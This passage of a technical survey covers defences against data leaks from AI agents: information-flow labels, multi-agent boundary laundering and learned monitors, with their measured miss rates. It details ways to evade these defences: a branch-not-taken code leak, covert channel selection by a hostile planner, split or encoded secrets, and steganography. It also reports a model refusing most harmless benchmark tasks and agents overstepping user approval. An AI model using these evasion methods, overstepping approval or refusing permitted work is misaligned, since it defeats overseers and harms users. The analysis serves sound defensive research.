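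- Termination-insensitive means that a secret may affect whether the program finishes. Runs that the software stops because a check failed also count as unfinished.

Stating this precisely took some care. Let μ₀ and μ₁ give the probability of each visible result from two starting states that look alike. Each adds up to at most 1, and whatever is missing is the probability that the run produces no result. The theorem guarantees that there is some ω, also adding up to at most 1, with

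μ₀ ≤ ω and μ₁ ≤ ω for every visible result.

Some made-up numbers show what this permits. Three starting states look alike to the observer, and the visible result is either "yes" or "no".

| Starting state | "yes" | "no" | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

For A and B, the smallest possible ω takes the larger entry in each column, so its total is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. This is at most 1, so the pair is consistent with the theorem. A and B could have the same probabilities if more of their runs finished. For A and C, the total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so extra finished runs could not make their probabilities the same, and no program in LLMbda can behave this way.

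Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but found that this was the wrong definition. It would count A and B as different, because 67% of finished runs from A give "yes" and 75% from B do, even though A and B may differ only in how often a "no" run gets stuck. The definition they adopted also limits the size of the leak. The statistical distance between μ₀ and μ₁ is at most the average probability of getting no result. For A and B this limit is 0.15, and the actual distance is 0.05. If every run finishes, the probabilities must be identical.

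The proof compares each program with a simplified version that returns an empty placeholder as soon as a computation's label rises above what the observer may see. The simplified version never uses the secret, so it gives the same probabilities from both starting states. It also skips computations that might get stuck, so it produces each visible result at least as often as the original. Its probabilities are therefore the ω in the theorem.

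LLMbda's guarantee holds even when the model writes the program. LLMbda runs generated code under the label of the conversation that produced it, so nothing the code computes can have a less restrictive label. The proof needs no assumption about how the software turns the model's reply into code.

Garby and colleagues wrote both their proofs and the interpreter that runs the agents in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The theorems therefore apply to the program that calls the model. CaMeL's tracking rules exist only as Python code, which is harder to audit.

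The theorem treats each of the model's replies as a random draw that depends only on the conversation so far. The proof therefore doesn't cover a model service that carries information from one conversation into another. Garby and colleagues also mention that they represent tools and data sources as parts of the program, although real ones are outside it.

An LLMbda program can use an operation called `endorse` to treat untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that this weakens only the integrity guarantee. Secrets can't affect public results, whatever text an attacker supplies and whatever the program endorses, except by affecting whether the program produces a result.

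### A leak through a branch not taken

Garby and colleagues use a bank balance to show how tracking can go wrong without a proof. A program that emails an outsider if the balance exceeds some threshold is easy to catch. The condition reads the secret balance, so CaMeL treats everything inside the branch as depending on it and refuses to send the email. The program below, which follows a pattern that computer scientists have known since the 1970s, gets around this:

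```python
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

CaMeL raises a variable's label when it runs an assignment inside a secret branch. It does nothing to a variable whose assignment it skips.

| Line | Balance above the threshold | Balance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| `tmp = False` | runs, and `tmp` becomes secret | skipped, so `tmp` stays public |
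| `rich = False` | skipped, so `rich` stays public and true | runs under a public condition, so `rich` is public and false |
| `send_email(...)` | the outsider gets an email | the outsider gets nothing |

In both cases `rich` ends up with a public label, even though its value reveals whether the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL therefore treats the last condition as harmless and lets the email go out.

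LLMbda avoids this by refusing to change public state inside a branch that depends on a secret. In the calculus, the state that changes is the conversation. Garby and colleagues tested a program that tells the model x is false, then tells it x is true if a secret is true, and finally asks for x. The interpreter stopped the program when it tried to send the conditional message. If the secret had been false, the program would have continued. So someone who can see whether the program stopped still learns one bit, which is the exception that "termination-insensitive" allows. (Garby and colleagues also show that the code around CaMeL retries failed runs, which lets an attacker collect such bits one after another.)

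An outside attacker can't normally put the balance program into a CaMeL agent, because the planner writes the plan before it reads any untrusted text. The planner is also unlikely to write such a contorted program by accident. The flaw matters more if the planner is hostile, or if an attacker's text reaches it by another route, such as a message from another agent.

### Why secure agents can be insecure together

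In the three-agent system that Peters-Gill and colleagues built, the notification agent mistook text planted in the database for part of its user's request. They call this problem boundary laundering, and they prove that it extends far beyond their example.

The proof covers systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent can call the agents below it as tools. It assumes that a user can ask an agent to call a tool and either return the result or use it in a second call. Under that assumption, a system with more than one agent lacks control-flow integrity if any tool returns untrusted data. If the agent with that tool can call another agent, some request will make it read the data and pass it on as an instruction. If it has no agents below it, its parent can ask it for the data and then call it again with that data in the new instruction. In both cases, untrusted text reaches a planner. The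 assumption is mild, since orchestrators mostly pass results from one agent to another.

CaMeL still helps when an attack has to take over one particular agent. In OMNI-Leak, an earlier attack, instructions planted in public data make a database agent query a private database. With CaMeL on every agent, the attack failed in all five trials because the planted text never reached the database agent's planner.

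The fix by Peters-Gill and colleagues separates the instruction in each message from the data, which travels in variables that the receiving planner can't read. The interpreter enforces two rules:

- The instruction can't depend on any tool's output.
- The variables keep their labels when they pass to the next agent.

The first rule lets one replace each call to another agent in the top agent's plan with that agent's own plan. The result is a single plan for the whole system that depends only on trusted information. The second rule matters for confidentiality because, if the applicants' records reached the notification agent as ordinary text, a permitted-flow check there would have no information about who may read them.

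Attack success rates varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With CaMeL on each agent, these rates fell to 0.5% and 0.4%, and no attacks succeeded against the other three models. All the attacks that still succeeded were cases of boundary laundering.

The fix stopped these too, but the tests can barely distinguish so few successes from none. Even with no successes in 949 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for each model reaches 0.4%. The argument about the combined plan is better evidence for the fix, but it assumes that the interpreter detects every instruction that depends on a tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their interpreter inherits the flaw with skipped assignments, so it could miss some of these instructions.

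The protection reduces task completion less with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator delegates industrial maintenance tasks to four specialist agents. Running CaMeL on each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The fix lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for those two.

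On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the trend was similar but less regular. Fable 5 made the trend harder to see by refusing 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Most failures occurred because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. A better model can foresee more of the cases its program will need to handle, which would explain the trend, but some tasks need a step that the model can identify only after seeing a tool's result.

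### What the guarantees take for granted

Costa and colleagues and Kolluri and colleagues state most of the assumptions behind FIDES openly, and several of them apply to the other systems too:

- The user is trusted. Software normally labels the user's messages as trusted and public, so if the user pastes a stranger's text into a request, that text becomes trusted as well.
- The planner's model is trusted.
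- The tools do what they are supposed to do. A search tool that secretly passed its queries to another company would be an outbound channel that no policy covers.
- System messages and tool descriptions are trusted. The planner reads them as guidance, so a malicious tool description would reach it as trusted text.
- The labels are correct where data enters the system. Garby and colleagues add that the developer must keep a check at every sensitive tool.
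- Outsiders can't see the exchanges between the agent and its model. The proof of explicit secrecy also leaves out side channels such as timing and the length of network packets.

When the software labels a tool call as trusted, this means only that trusted text led to the call. The planner's model may still have misunderstood that text or have aims of its own, so trusting the model requires more than keeping untrusted text away from it.

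### When the planner makes a mistake or works against the user

In a version of the Project X example without the stranger's email, the user asks the agent to send a progress report to the manager. The agent also has access to a salary list that only the user and the HR department may read. The planner issues a call to send the salary list to an outside address. The checks treat this call the same way whether it is a mistake or deliberate.

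For a call send(r, x), let R be the set of people who would receive x. The two policies are then:

- trusted action: the choice of tool and the recipient r both have trusted labels
- permitted flow: R ⊆ readers(x)

The call satisfies trusted action because no untrusted text has entered the conversation, but it fails permitted flow because the outsider isn't allowed to read the list.

| Rule for outbound calls | What happens to the salary list |
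|---|---|
| Trusted action alone | sent to the outsider |
| Permitted flow alone | blocked |
| Both required | blocked |
| Either one is enough | sent to the outsider |

Kolluri and colleagues use the last rule. While the planner's context is trusted, this rule lets the planner send any data to any recipient it names, because a trusted context already meets one of the two conditions. The software checks who may read the data only after untrusted text has entered the context. A hostile planner could avoid that check by leaving strangers' emails unopened in their variables.

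The rule assumes that the user intended any release from a trusted context. That assumption fails if the planner is faulty. The hasty password change in the FIDES banking test passed every check. That error leaked nothing, but the same checks would also have allowed a mistaken disclosure.

Permitted flow is more robust because it doesn't depend on what led the planner to make the tool call. If the labels are right, even a confused or hostile model can't copy the salary list directly to anyone outside the list's permitted readers, though it can still share too much with those readers.

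A hostile planner could also leak the list indirectly. Suppose it has read a four-digit salary and holds eight public web pages in variables. It can email one of the pages to an accomplice, choosing which page according to the salary. Permitted flow allows each email because everyone may read a public page. Each choice carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so five emails are enough to convey any of the 10,000 possible numbers. Explicit secrecy doesn't rule this out, since nothing copies the salary into a message.

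Noninterference does rule it out, except for what an observer can learn from a run that stops. Garby and colleagues conclude that in LLMbda even a fully compromised model can't write a plan that gets past the tools' checks, as long as the plan endorses nothing. If the plan does endorse untrusted data, the confidentiality guarantee still holds. It wouldn't hold under the either-or rule, because a user who wrongly endorsed a malicious email would leave the context trusted, and the planner could then follow the email's instructions and send out anything.

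A developer who doesn't want to depend on the planner can require permitted flow for every outbound call and ask a person about any call that fails the check. In the original Project X request, the system would ask the user before sending the summary to the manager.

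## How do learned monitors work, and how often do they miss a leak?

Labels don't stop an agent from oversharing with permitted readers, as in the background-check example. A learned monitor can catch some of these disclosures, but it makes mistakes, and its error rate depends a lot on which part of the agent's work it reads.

### Incoming text

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incoming monitor in Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. The monitor scans file contents, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the software still passes the text on, but adds a warning telling the agent to treat it with suspicion and keep to the user's request.

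In the Project X example, an integrity label marks every email from outside the company as untrusted, including a customer's harmless question. A monitor on incoming email is meant to flag only the one with the planted line, so the agent can handle the rest normally, but it can't prevent oversharing.

### Outgoing text

An outgoing monitor takes the message the agent is about to send and returns a score or a verdict. The simplest monitors search for strings that look like passwords or card numbers. A monitor that uses a language model can also judge meaning, for example whether a food bank coordinator needs to know about a volunteer's addiction.

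Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, plant fake credentials, called honeytokens, next to the real ones and flag any reply that contains a fake. False alarms are rare because no legitimate reply needs a fake password. But the method only catches a thief who takes a fake. Suppose the model's input holds m real credentials and k fakes, the attacker takes one at random, and the detector misses a share β of the leaked fakes. The chance of catching the attacker is then

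k/(m + k) × (1 − β).

With two real credentials, eight fakes and β = 0.01, the chance of catching a leak is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. An attacker who can work out which credential the agent really uses will avoid the fakes, and the chance of catching the leak then drops towards zero.

Most outgoing monitors score each message separately, so they can miss a password that the agent gives away one character at a time. NIMBUS, another part of Chauhan and Revankar's prototype, keeps a running total instead. A trained model compares each reply with the real secret and 16 decoys, and divides its confidence among the 17 candidates. If the real secret gets a share p, the reply adds

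log₂(17p) bits

to the total. A share of 1/17 adds nothing, because the reply points to the real secret no better than chance would. A share of 1 adds log₂ 17, about 4.1 bits, which is the most that one reply can add. In the main test, the software blocked replies once the total reached 10 bits.

The test used 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight small leaks. NIMBUS detected 90% of the conversations and blocked nothing legitimate. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that checked each turn separately, detected 12%. However, NIMBUS can miss a large leak made in a single reply. No reply can add more than 4.1 bits to the total, so an agent that gave away a whole password at once would stay under the limit of 10, which takes at least three replies to reach. Chauhan and Revankar leave such leaks to their other monitors. The conversations that NIMBUS missed in the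 test ended before the total got high enough, and starting a new conversation resets the count.

### Tool calls in context

A third kind of monitor checks whether the user's request authorises the tool call that the agent proposes. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and either allows the latest call or blocks it with a reason.

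Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the monitor, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision. It also withholds tool results, because they might contain planted instructions. The monitor could still catch the theft in the Project X example, because the call doesn't match the user's request.

When Anthropic added the explanations and tool results back in, the monitor did worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which the agent went further than the user had approved. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested. One drawback of the design Anthropic chose is that it has no record of where data came from, which labels would provide. If the agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the monitor can't determine whether the agent found the name in a tool result or made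 it up.

This kind of monitor can catch honest mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the call. Information-flow control would also have blocked it, but only if someone had labelled the report confidential.

Anthropic has since given the monitor some label-like information. Before the agent uploads code, the monitor now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same upload can be routine in one place and a leak in another. A model still determines how that information affects the verdict on the call.

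The text of a command can also hide what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a script whose name suggests it checks a project's dependencies. When it ran, it read a file of credentials and tried to connect to the internet. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container with the network switched off, then gives a language model a short report of what happened. If the model flags a problem, Caper undoes the changes.

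Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 coding tasks, 104 of which could end in an information leak. Harm of some kind occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. These figures don't measure how often the systems missed a leak, because in some of the harmless runs the agent may never have tried anything dangerous.

A monitor's accuracy also depends on whether it judges what the agent did or what the conversation contains. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, took AgentDojo runs with planted instructions and had a language model write continuations in which the agent either obeyed or refused. They then compared two monitors built on the same model, Google's Gemma 4. The monitor that judged the combined intent of all the tasks in the conversation scored a random harmful conversation above a random harmless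 one only 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. The monitor that judged the agent's current action did so 98.5% of the time.

This is probably because the planted instruction appears in both sets of conversations, so only the agent's response differs. A monitor that reacts to the instruction detects the attack but not whether it succeeded.

### The model's activations

The fourth kind reads activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while processing text. This requires access to the model's inner workings, which companies that sell models over the internet don't normally give their customers.

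Chauhan and Revankar's version, CIFT, takes activations from the last quarter of the model's layers after the model has read the prompt but before it writes a word. For each layer, CIFT measures how far the activations z are from their usual values on 500 harmless prompts. In simplified form, the distance is

d = √ Σⱼ (zⱼ − μⱼ)² / sⱼ²,

where μⱼ is the average of the j-th number on the harmless prompts and sⱼ is its usual spread. A small neural network turns the distances for all the layers into a verdict.

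CIFT tries to detect whether the model is about to use a credential, whereas a label records that the model has read it. CIFT acts before the model produces any output, so an attacker can't evade it just by having the model encode the secret. On a mixture of public prompt-injection benchmarks, CIFT caught 88% of attacks with 1.5% false alarms. An input filter caught 60% with 15% false alarms, and an output filter caught 55% with 8% false alarms.

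Chauhan and Revankar acknowledge that those results come from favourable conditions. They used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and they knew where the credentials were in the prompt. Their prototype also doesn't cover credentials leaked through tool-call arguments, which is a serious gap because agents send most of their data through tools.

### Why most alarms can be false

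Anthropic's auto mode, which checks calls in two stages, illustrates the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The first stage gives a fast yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about the calls that the first flagged. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 1.8% of synthetic attempts to steal data. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 5.7%.

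Even a small false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms when leaks are rare. Let π be the share of calls that are leak attempts, r the share of attempts that the monitor catches, and f its false-alarm rate. The probability that an alarm is real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose one call in 10,000 is a leak attempt, and the monitor catches 95% of leak attempts but also flags 1% of harmless calls. In 10,000 calls, it raises about 100 false alarms and catches 0.95 leak attempts on average, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. The table applies the same hypothetical leak frequency to Anthropic's published rates for synthetic thefts.

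| Monitor | Leaks caught | False alarms in 10,000 calls | False alarms per leak caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 100 | 105 |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 98.2% | 850 | 865 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 94.3% | 40 | 42 |

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. If a security team had to read every alarm, 42 false ones for each real one would be a heavy load. Claude Code tells the agent why it blocked an action, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so most false alarms only lead to a retry. Claude Code asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

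Benchmarks can hide how far false alarms would outnumber real attacks in ordinary use, because attacks make up a much larger share of the benchmark. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid F1, a common accuracy score, and report the share of harmful conversations a monitor catches while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. Their best action-judging monitor caught 99.7% of the injection attacks at that setting. But if one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations for each attack.

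Changing the threshold doesn't always prevent false alarms. In a test reported in *Parallax* (2026), the strictest configuration blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. A classifier trained on the text of prompt injections caused 14 of those blocks. It classified actions such as sending an email or writing a file as attacks with its maximum confidence of 1.00, so any threshold that let them through would have blocked nothing. With the default settings, the software sent these kinds of action to a language model instead, and blocked none of the 50.

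Clearer instructions can reduce both missed violations and false alarms. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 24 models on synthetic tool calls that might break any of 28 rules. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised the catch rate of one model, Jev 1.14, from 89.3% to 98.2% and cut its needless interruptions from 30.6% to 4.8% of 252 harmless actions. Beno works for a company that sells this kind of check, but he has released the data and rule texts so others can repeat the test.

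### What published tests have found

Auto mode is a useful case because both its developer and outsiders have measured it. Anthropic's 5.7% miss rate comes from 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, many of them disguised. On 52 real overeager actions, only some of which would have been leaks, the monitor missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

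*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness by making the user's authorisation deliberately ambiguous. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that went too far, or 81.0%, and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Some of the misses never reached the monitor, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check. Among the actions that did reach it, the miss rate was still 70.3%. The paper used hard cases about the scope of an action, so its figure is compatible with Anthropic's. A monitor that does well on obvious theft can still do badly when consent is unclear, as it often is in office work.

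In newer results that Anthropic published in August 2026, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, including attempts to steal data. Anthropic then gave the monitor more information about the code repositories and explicit rules for handling data, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had held back, the updated monitor caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

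A separate experiment compared the monitor with people. A research company placed one clearly dangerous command among the permission requests that 1,053 paid testers received during a coding session. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode missed 11%.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against the three Claude models that ran with auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the monitor off, so the test is weak evidence about the monitor. The test is more informative about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. However, Anthropic was comparing its product with a competitor's, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer shortly before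 Anthropic published the results.

| Monitor | Test | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 (Anthropic) | 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 5.7% | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls |
| Auto mode, March 2026 (Anthropic) | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | as above |
| Auto mode (Ji and colleagues) | 253 actions with ambiguous authorisation | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 (Anthropic) | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | 7% | not reported |
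| Jev 1.14 with examples (Beno) | synthetic tool calls | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 4, judging actions (Pramod and colleagues) | injections from AgentDojo | 0.3% | up to 10% |
| Activation monitor CIFT (Chauhan and Revankar) | public injection benchmarks | 12% | 1.5% |
| Input filter (Chauhan and Revankar) | public injection benchmarks | 40% | 15% |
| Output filter (Chauhan and Revankar) | public injection benchmarks | 45% | 8% |

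The test sets differ too much in difficulty for the rows to be read as a ranking. A monitor also has to catch a leak in time, since nobody can recall data once it has left. Pramod and colleagues found that their action-judging monitor could raise its first alarm in time on 94.9% of injection attacks. They counted an alarm as in time if it came after the agent's first harmful step but no later than the step that completed the attack.

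Attackers who adapt to a defence can raise its miss rate far above the published figure.

### FLOWSEAL: labels with a learned release check

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) measured how large that rise can be and tested a label-based defence on the same attacks. The attacker is an outsider who writes to someone's personal agent to get private information. In the main scenario, Jane's agent knows about Mark's mental-health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants the details. The tools work as intended and nobody uses prompt injection, so the attacker has to mislead the agent about what it is doing.

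The researchers compared their system, FLOWSEAL, with five defences that depend on a language model's judgement. Four are instructions to the agent itself, and three of those came from SPR, an automated search that repeatedly improves attacks and defences against each other. The best known of these three, D2, tells the agent to check who is asking, request consent from the person the data concerns, and wait for an answer. The fifth, FAN-LCF, uses a language model to filter outgoing messages, so it is the closest of the five to the monitors described above.

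The earlier attacks relied on false urgency and faked consent. In the new ones, the attacker presents the disclosure as ordinary shared work, infers information from how the agent edits a document, or splits the exchange between two channels. The agent often doesn't recognize that anyone has asked for private information, so it never starts the checks in its instructions.

| Defence | Items leaked, earlier attacks | Items leaked, new attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
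|---|---|---|---|
| SPR D1 (consent instructions) | 3.4–3.6% | 13.3–54.7% | 75.9% |
| SPR D2 (consent procedure) | 1.9–3.0% | 43.8–75.6% | 44.7% |
| SPR D3 (further refined) | 1.2–1.7% | 39.7–69.7% | 60.7% |
| PrivacyLens (privacy instructions) | 14.3–32.5% | 43.8–89.9% | 56.8% |
| FAN-LCF (output filter) | 18.6–19.2% | 54.2–63.9% | 25.1% |
| FLOWSEAL | 0.0–0.3% | 0.5–2.3% | 72.4% |

D2 leaked less than D1 under the earlier attacks but more under every new one. Refining the instructions against known attacks evidently had not taught the agent to recognise a disclosure in an unfamiliar form. FLOWSEAL's highest leak rate on any test set was 3.3%, on scenarios from another benchmark.

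FLOWSEAL puts the decisive checks in software outside the agent's conversation:

1. The person whose data it is, or an automated process, registers each sensitive record with its owner and permitted readers.
2. The software assumes from the start that the agent may know all of these records.
3. Before each outbound call, the software identifies the recipient and looks for records that this person may not read. If there are none, it sends the message.
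4. Otherwise, a separate language model receives those records and the proposed message, and nothing else. It answers SAFE or BLOCKED.
5. If the answer is BLOCKED, the agent can rewrite the message or ask the owner for permission.

In symbols, the content c may go to destination d only if

ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE.

The function `declassify` is the language model in step 4. Shim and colleagues prove that no content derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless this model wrongly answers SAFE. FLOWSEAL is therefore a hybrid. Labels ensure that the check happens and select the records to compare with the outgoing text, but the check itself is a learned monitor. The monitor doesn't read the conversation, so Emily can influence it only through what she gets the agent to write.

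The researchers then removed one part at a time and repeated one of the new attacks:

| Version of FLOWSEAL | Items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No release check, block all unknown recipients | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| No release check, allow all unknown recipients | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No privacy instructions to the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |

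With strict labels and no learned release check, the agent completed no tasks. This was partly because, in the simulation, every recipient was unknown and owners ignored all requests for permission. Still, the result shows that much of FLOWSEAL's usefulness comes from the release check.

The version that blocked every unknown recipient still had a measured leak rate of 1.3%. It should have leaked nothing, so either the grading was slightly off or some information went out by an unchecked route. Differences of about one percentage point in this study therefore mean little. Changing the model that graded the leaks raised the complete system's measured rate from 0.5% to as much as 1.0%.

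Shim and colleagues found that removing the instructions to the agent raised the leak rate from 0.5% to 8.8%. This suggests that the instructions are critical for security, although the paper describes them as not critical. A careful agent seems to send less to the release check, which gives the check fewer chances to make a mistake.

FLOWSEAL completed 72.4% of the tasks that required no private information, close to the best alternative's 75.9%. It did much worse in a test where the owner agreed to share private information whenever the agent asked, so disclosing it was the right outcome. FLOWSEAL's agent delivered only 32.7% of the items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the four other defences tested. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often. It asked 0.71 times per run on average, against 0.92 to 1.01 for the others, but that difference looks too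 small to explain the whole gap.

FLOWSEAL's overhead was moderate. Under attack, it raised the cost of a run from $0.092 with no defence to $0.109, and the time by 37%, from 5.44 to 7.45 seconds. Most of the extra work came from the agent rewriting blocked messages. D2 cost less than no defence, at $0.074, because its instructions led to shorter replies.

Shim and colleagues also ran a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, comparing FLOWSEAL with PrivacyChecker, in which a language model advises the agent but can't block a call. The agent leaked 34.7% of items with PrivacyChecker and none with FLOWSEAL. But the test counted only facts that appeared word for word, so it would have missed paraphrased leaks, which Shim and colleagues name as the main way to get past FLOWSEAL's release check. The check also sometimes blocks harmless messages that mention a protected record by name.

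The researchers didn't test FIDES, so the study leaves open how FLOWSEAL compares with stricter information-flow control. In the published design of FIDES, ordinary software checks each call, although the researchers write that FIDES relies on the model to enforce its policies. The agents in the study ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Current models might recognise more of these attacks without help, which would narrow the gap between FLOWSEAL and the defences that rely on instructions.

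An attacker could also split one protected fact across several messages that each look harmless. Shim and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it. Their release check evaluates each message separately, so it would need something like NIMBUS's running total to detect the leak.

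## Can a monitor catch data that leaves encoded or hidden?

An agent can get a secret past a monitor by splitting it across several messages or by changing its form. A monitor that compares outgoing text with protected records can recognise a salary copied from an HR list, and a good one can recognise a paraphrase. But if the agent encodes the figure using a rule the recipient knows, nothing in the message resembles the list, and the recipient can reverse the rule to recover the figure.

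A monitor can try to undo known transformations before it checks a request for secret data, but an attacker needs only one that the developer left out. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested this with a made-up secret and simulated tools that recorded requests without sending them. The agent had to summarise a web page containing planted instructions to send the secret to an outside server. One defence converted each outgoing request to a standard form and searched it for the secret. When the attack used an encoding that this defence didn't cover, the secret got past it every time. The model could reliably produce five of the six encodings tried in the study.

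A list of permitted destinations and a split between a planner and a reader, like the one in the dual-model designs, both stopped every attack without inspecting the message's contents. But the list also blocks legitimate requests to sites that aren't on it, and EchoLeak sent data out through an approved domain. A detector on incoming text also flagged all the reworded attacks, since encoding the secret doesn't disguise the instruction that asks for it. The set of attacks was fixed, though, so this result is weak evidence that the detector would catch attacks written to evade it.

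### A harmless answer and a leaking request

A monitor can also miss a leak if it reads only the agent's answer and the data leaves in a web request. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret and asked it to summarise a web page. The page's title, description, body or link text contained an instruction to send the secret to the attacker's server. They ran 16 versions of the attack 30 times each, and the agent contacted the server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. In 95% of those runs, the answer shown to the user looked harmless. The agent never contacted the server in 120 runs with harmless pages.

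The setup favoured the attacker because the model was small (7 billion parameters), its instructions contained no security rules, and the secret was already in its input. A current model would probably follow the attacker's instructions less often, but when it did, a monitor that reads only the final answer would still miss the leak.

Half the runs told the agent to divide the secret among four requests:

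| Instruction to the agent | Runs that contacted the attacker's server | Runs with recognisable sensitive data in the first request |
|---|---|---|
| Send the secret in one request | 238 of 240 | 96.7% |
| Divide it among four requests | 185 of 240 | 26.3% |

Splitting the secret across requests made each request look more innocent but also made the attack fail more often. The paper's figure for sensitive data in any of the first three requests, 15.8%, is impossible under its own definition because it is lower than the figure for the first request alone. A drop in the attack's success is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

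Lan and colleagues also tested filters that inspect the agent's requests. No data got out in 30 runs with either a keyword filter or a filter for random-looking strings. However, the filter for random-looking strings never blocked anything. The agent never tried to send data in those runs, although it had tried every time without a defence. A filter that acts after the model proposes a request shouldn't change how often the model proposes one, so this result is poor evidence that the filter works.

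### Messages hidden in ordinary text and images

An encoded secret may look odd, but steganography hides data in a message that looks ordinary. Any text involves choices that make no difference to a normal reader, such as which of two equally good words to use, and any picture contains variations too small to see. If the sender and recipient agree in advance on what some of these choices or variations mean, the message can carry hidden data while still serving its ordinary purpose.

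At the extreme, there is nothing for a monitor to detect. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, review theoretical work on methods that leave the probability of every possible text unchanged. If a monitor gives text x a score s(x) and blocks it at a threshold t, then for such a method

P(s(x) ≥ t | hidden data) = P(s(x) ≥ t | no hidden data).

If messages with hidden data are statistically identical to clean ones, a monitor flags both at the same rate. A monitor that flags 1% of clean messages would therefore catch only 1% of those with hidden data, however well its developer trained it. Practical hiding methods often leave traces that make the two kinds of message differ.

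A model can hide data in its replies even if no one has planted an instruction in an email. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes models that someone has altered to take private data from their input and hide it in ordinary-looking replies. From the outside, the altered models were indistinguishable from harmless ones, although spelling errors sometimes revealed the hidden signal.

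A model may leave traces of a secret even when nobody has asked it to. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, trained a decoder to infer facts about users, such as health conditions, from a model's routine replies. They compared it with a language model that judged whether the text revealed those facts. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate gives 0.319 for the decoder and 0.058 for the judge. The gap is smaller at the judge's false-alarm rate of 2.4%, where the decoder detected 14.0% of the facts that were present and the judge detected 8.2%. An attacker also has to study the particular model in advance. Even so, a reply that passes a check of its wording may still contain private information.

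### Why encoding doesn't remove a label

Information-flow control doesn't have to recognise the data, because encoding it doesn't change where it came from. For the salary list that only the user and HR may read, and any transformation f that the agent applies to it,

readers(f(list)) = readers(list) = {user, HR}.

The permitted-flow check blocks sending f's output to an outsider, whether that output is a copy, a summary or apparent nonsense. Lan and colleagues make the same argument about a secret split into fragments, each of which looks harmless but can be identified by its origin. They didn't build or test a system that tracks origins.

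A label doesn't stop hidden data from leaving in a message that the policy permits. A letter to HR could contain a hidden copy of the salary list and pass the check, since HR may read the list. If HR then published the letter, the hidden copy would be published too, and the agent's labels could not prevent it. Labels also protect only data that has been marked as confidential. If the user pastes a password into a request, software that treats all user messages as public will let the agent send the password anywhere, encoded or not.

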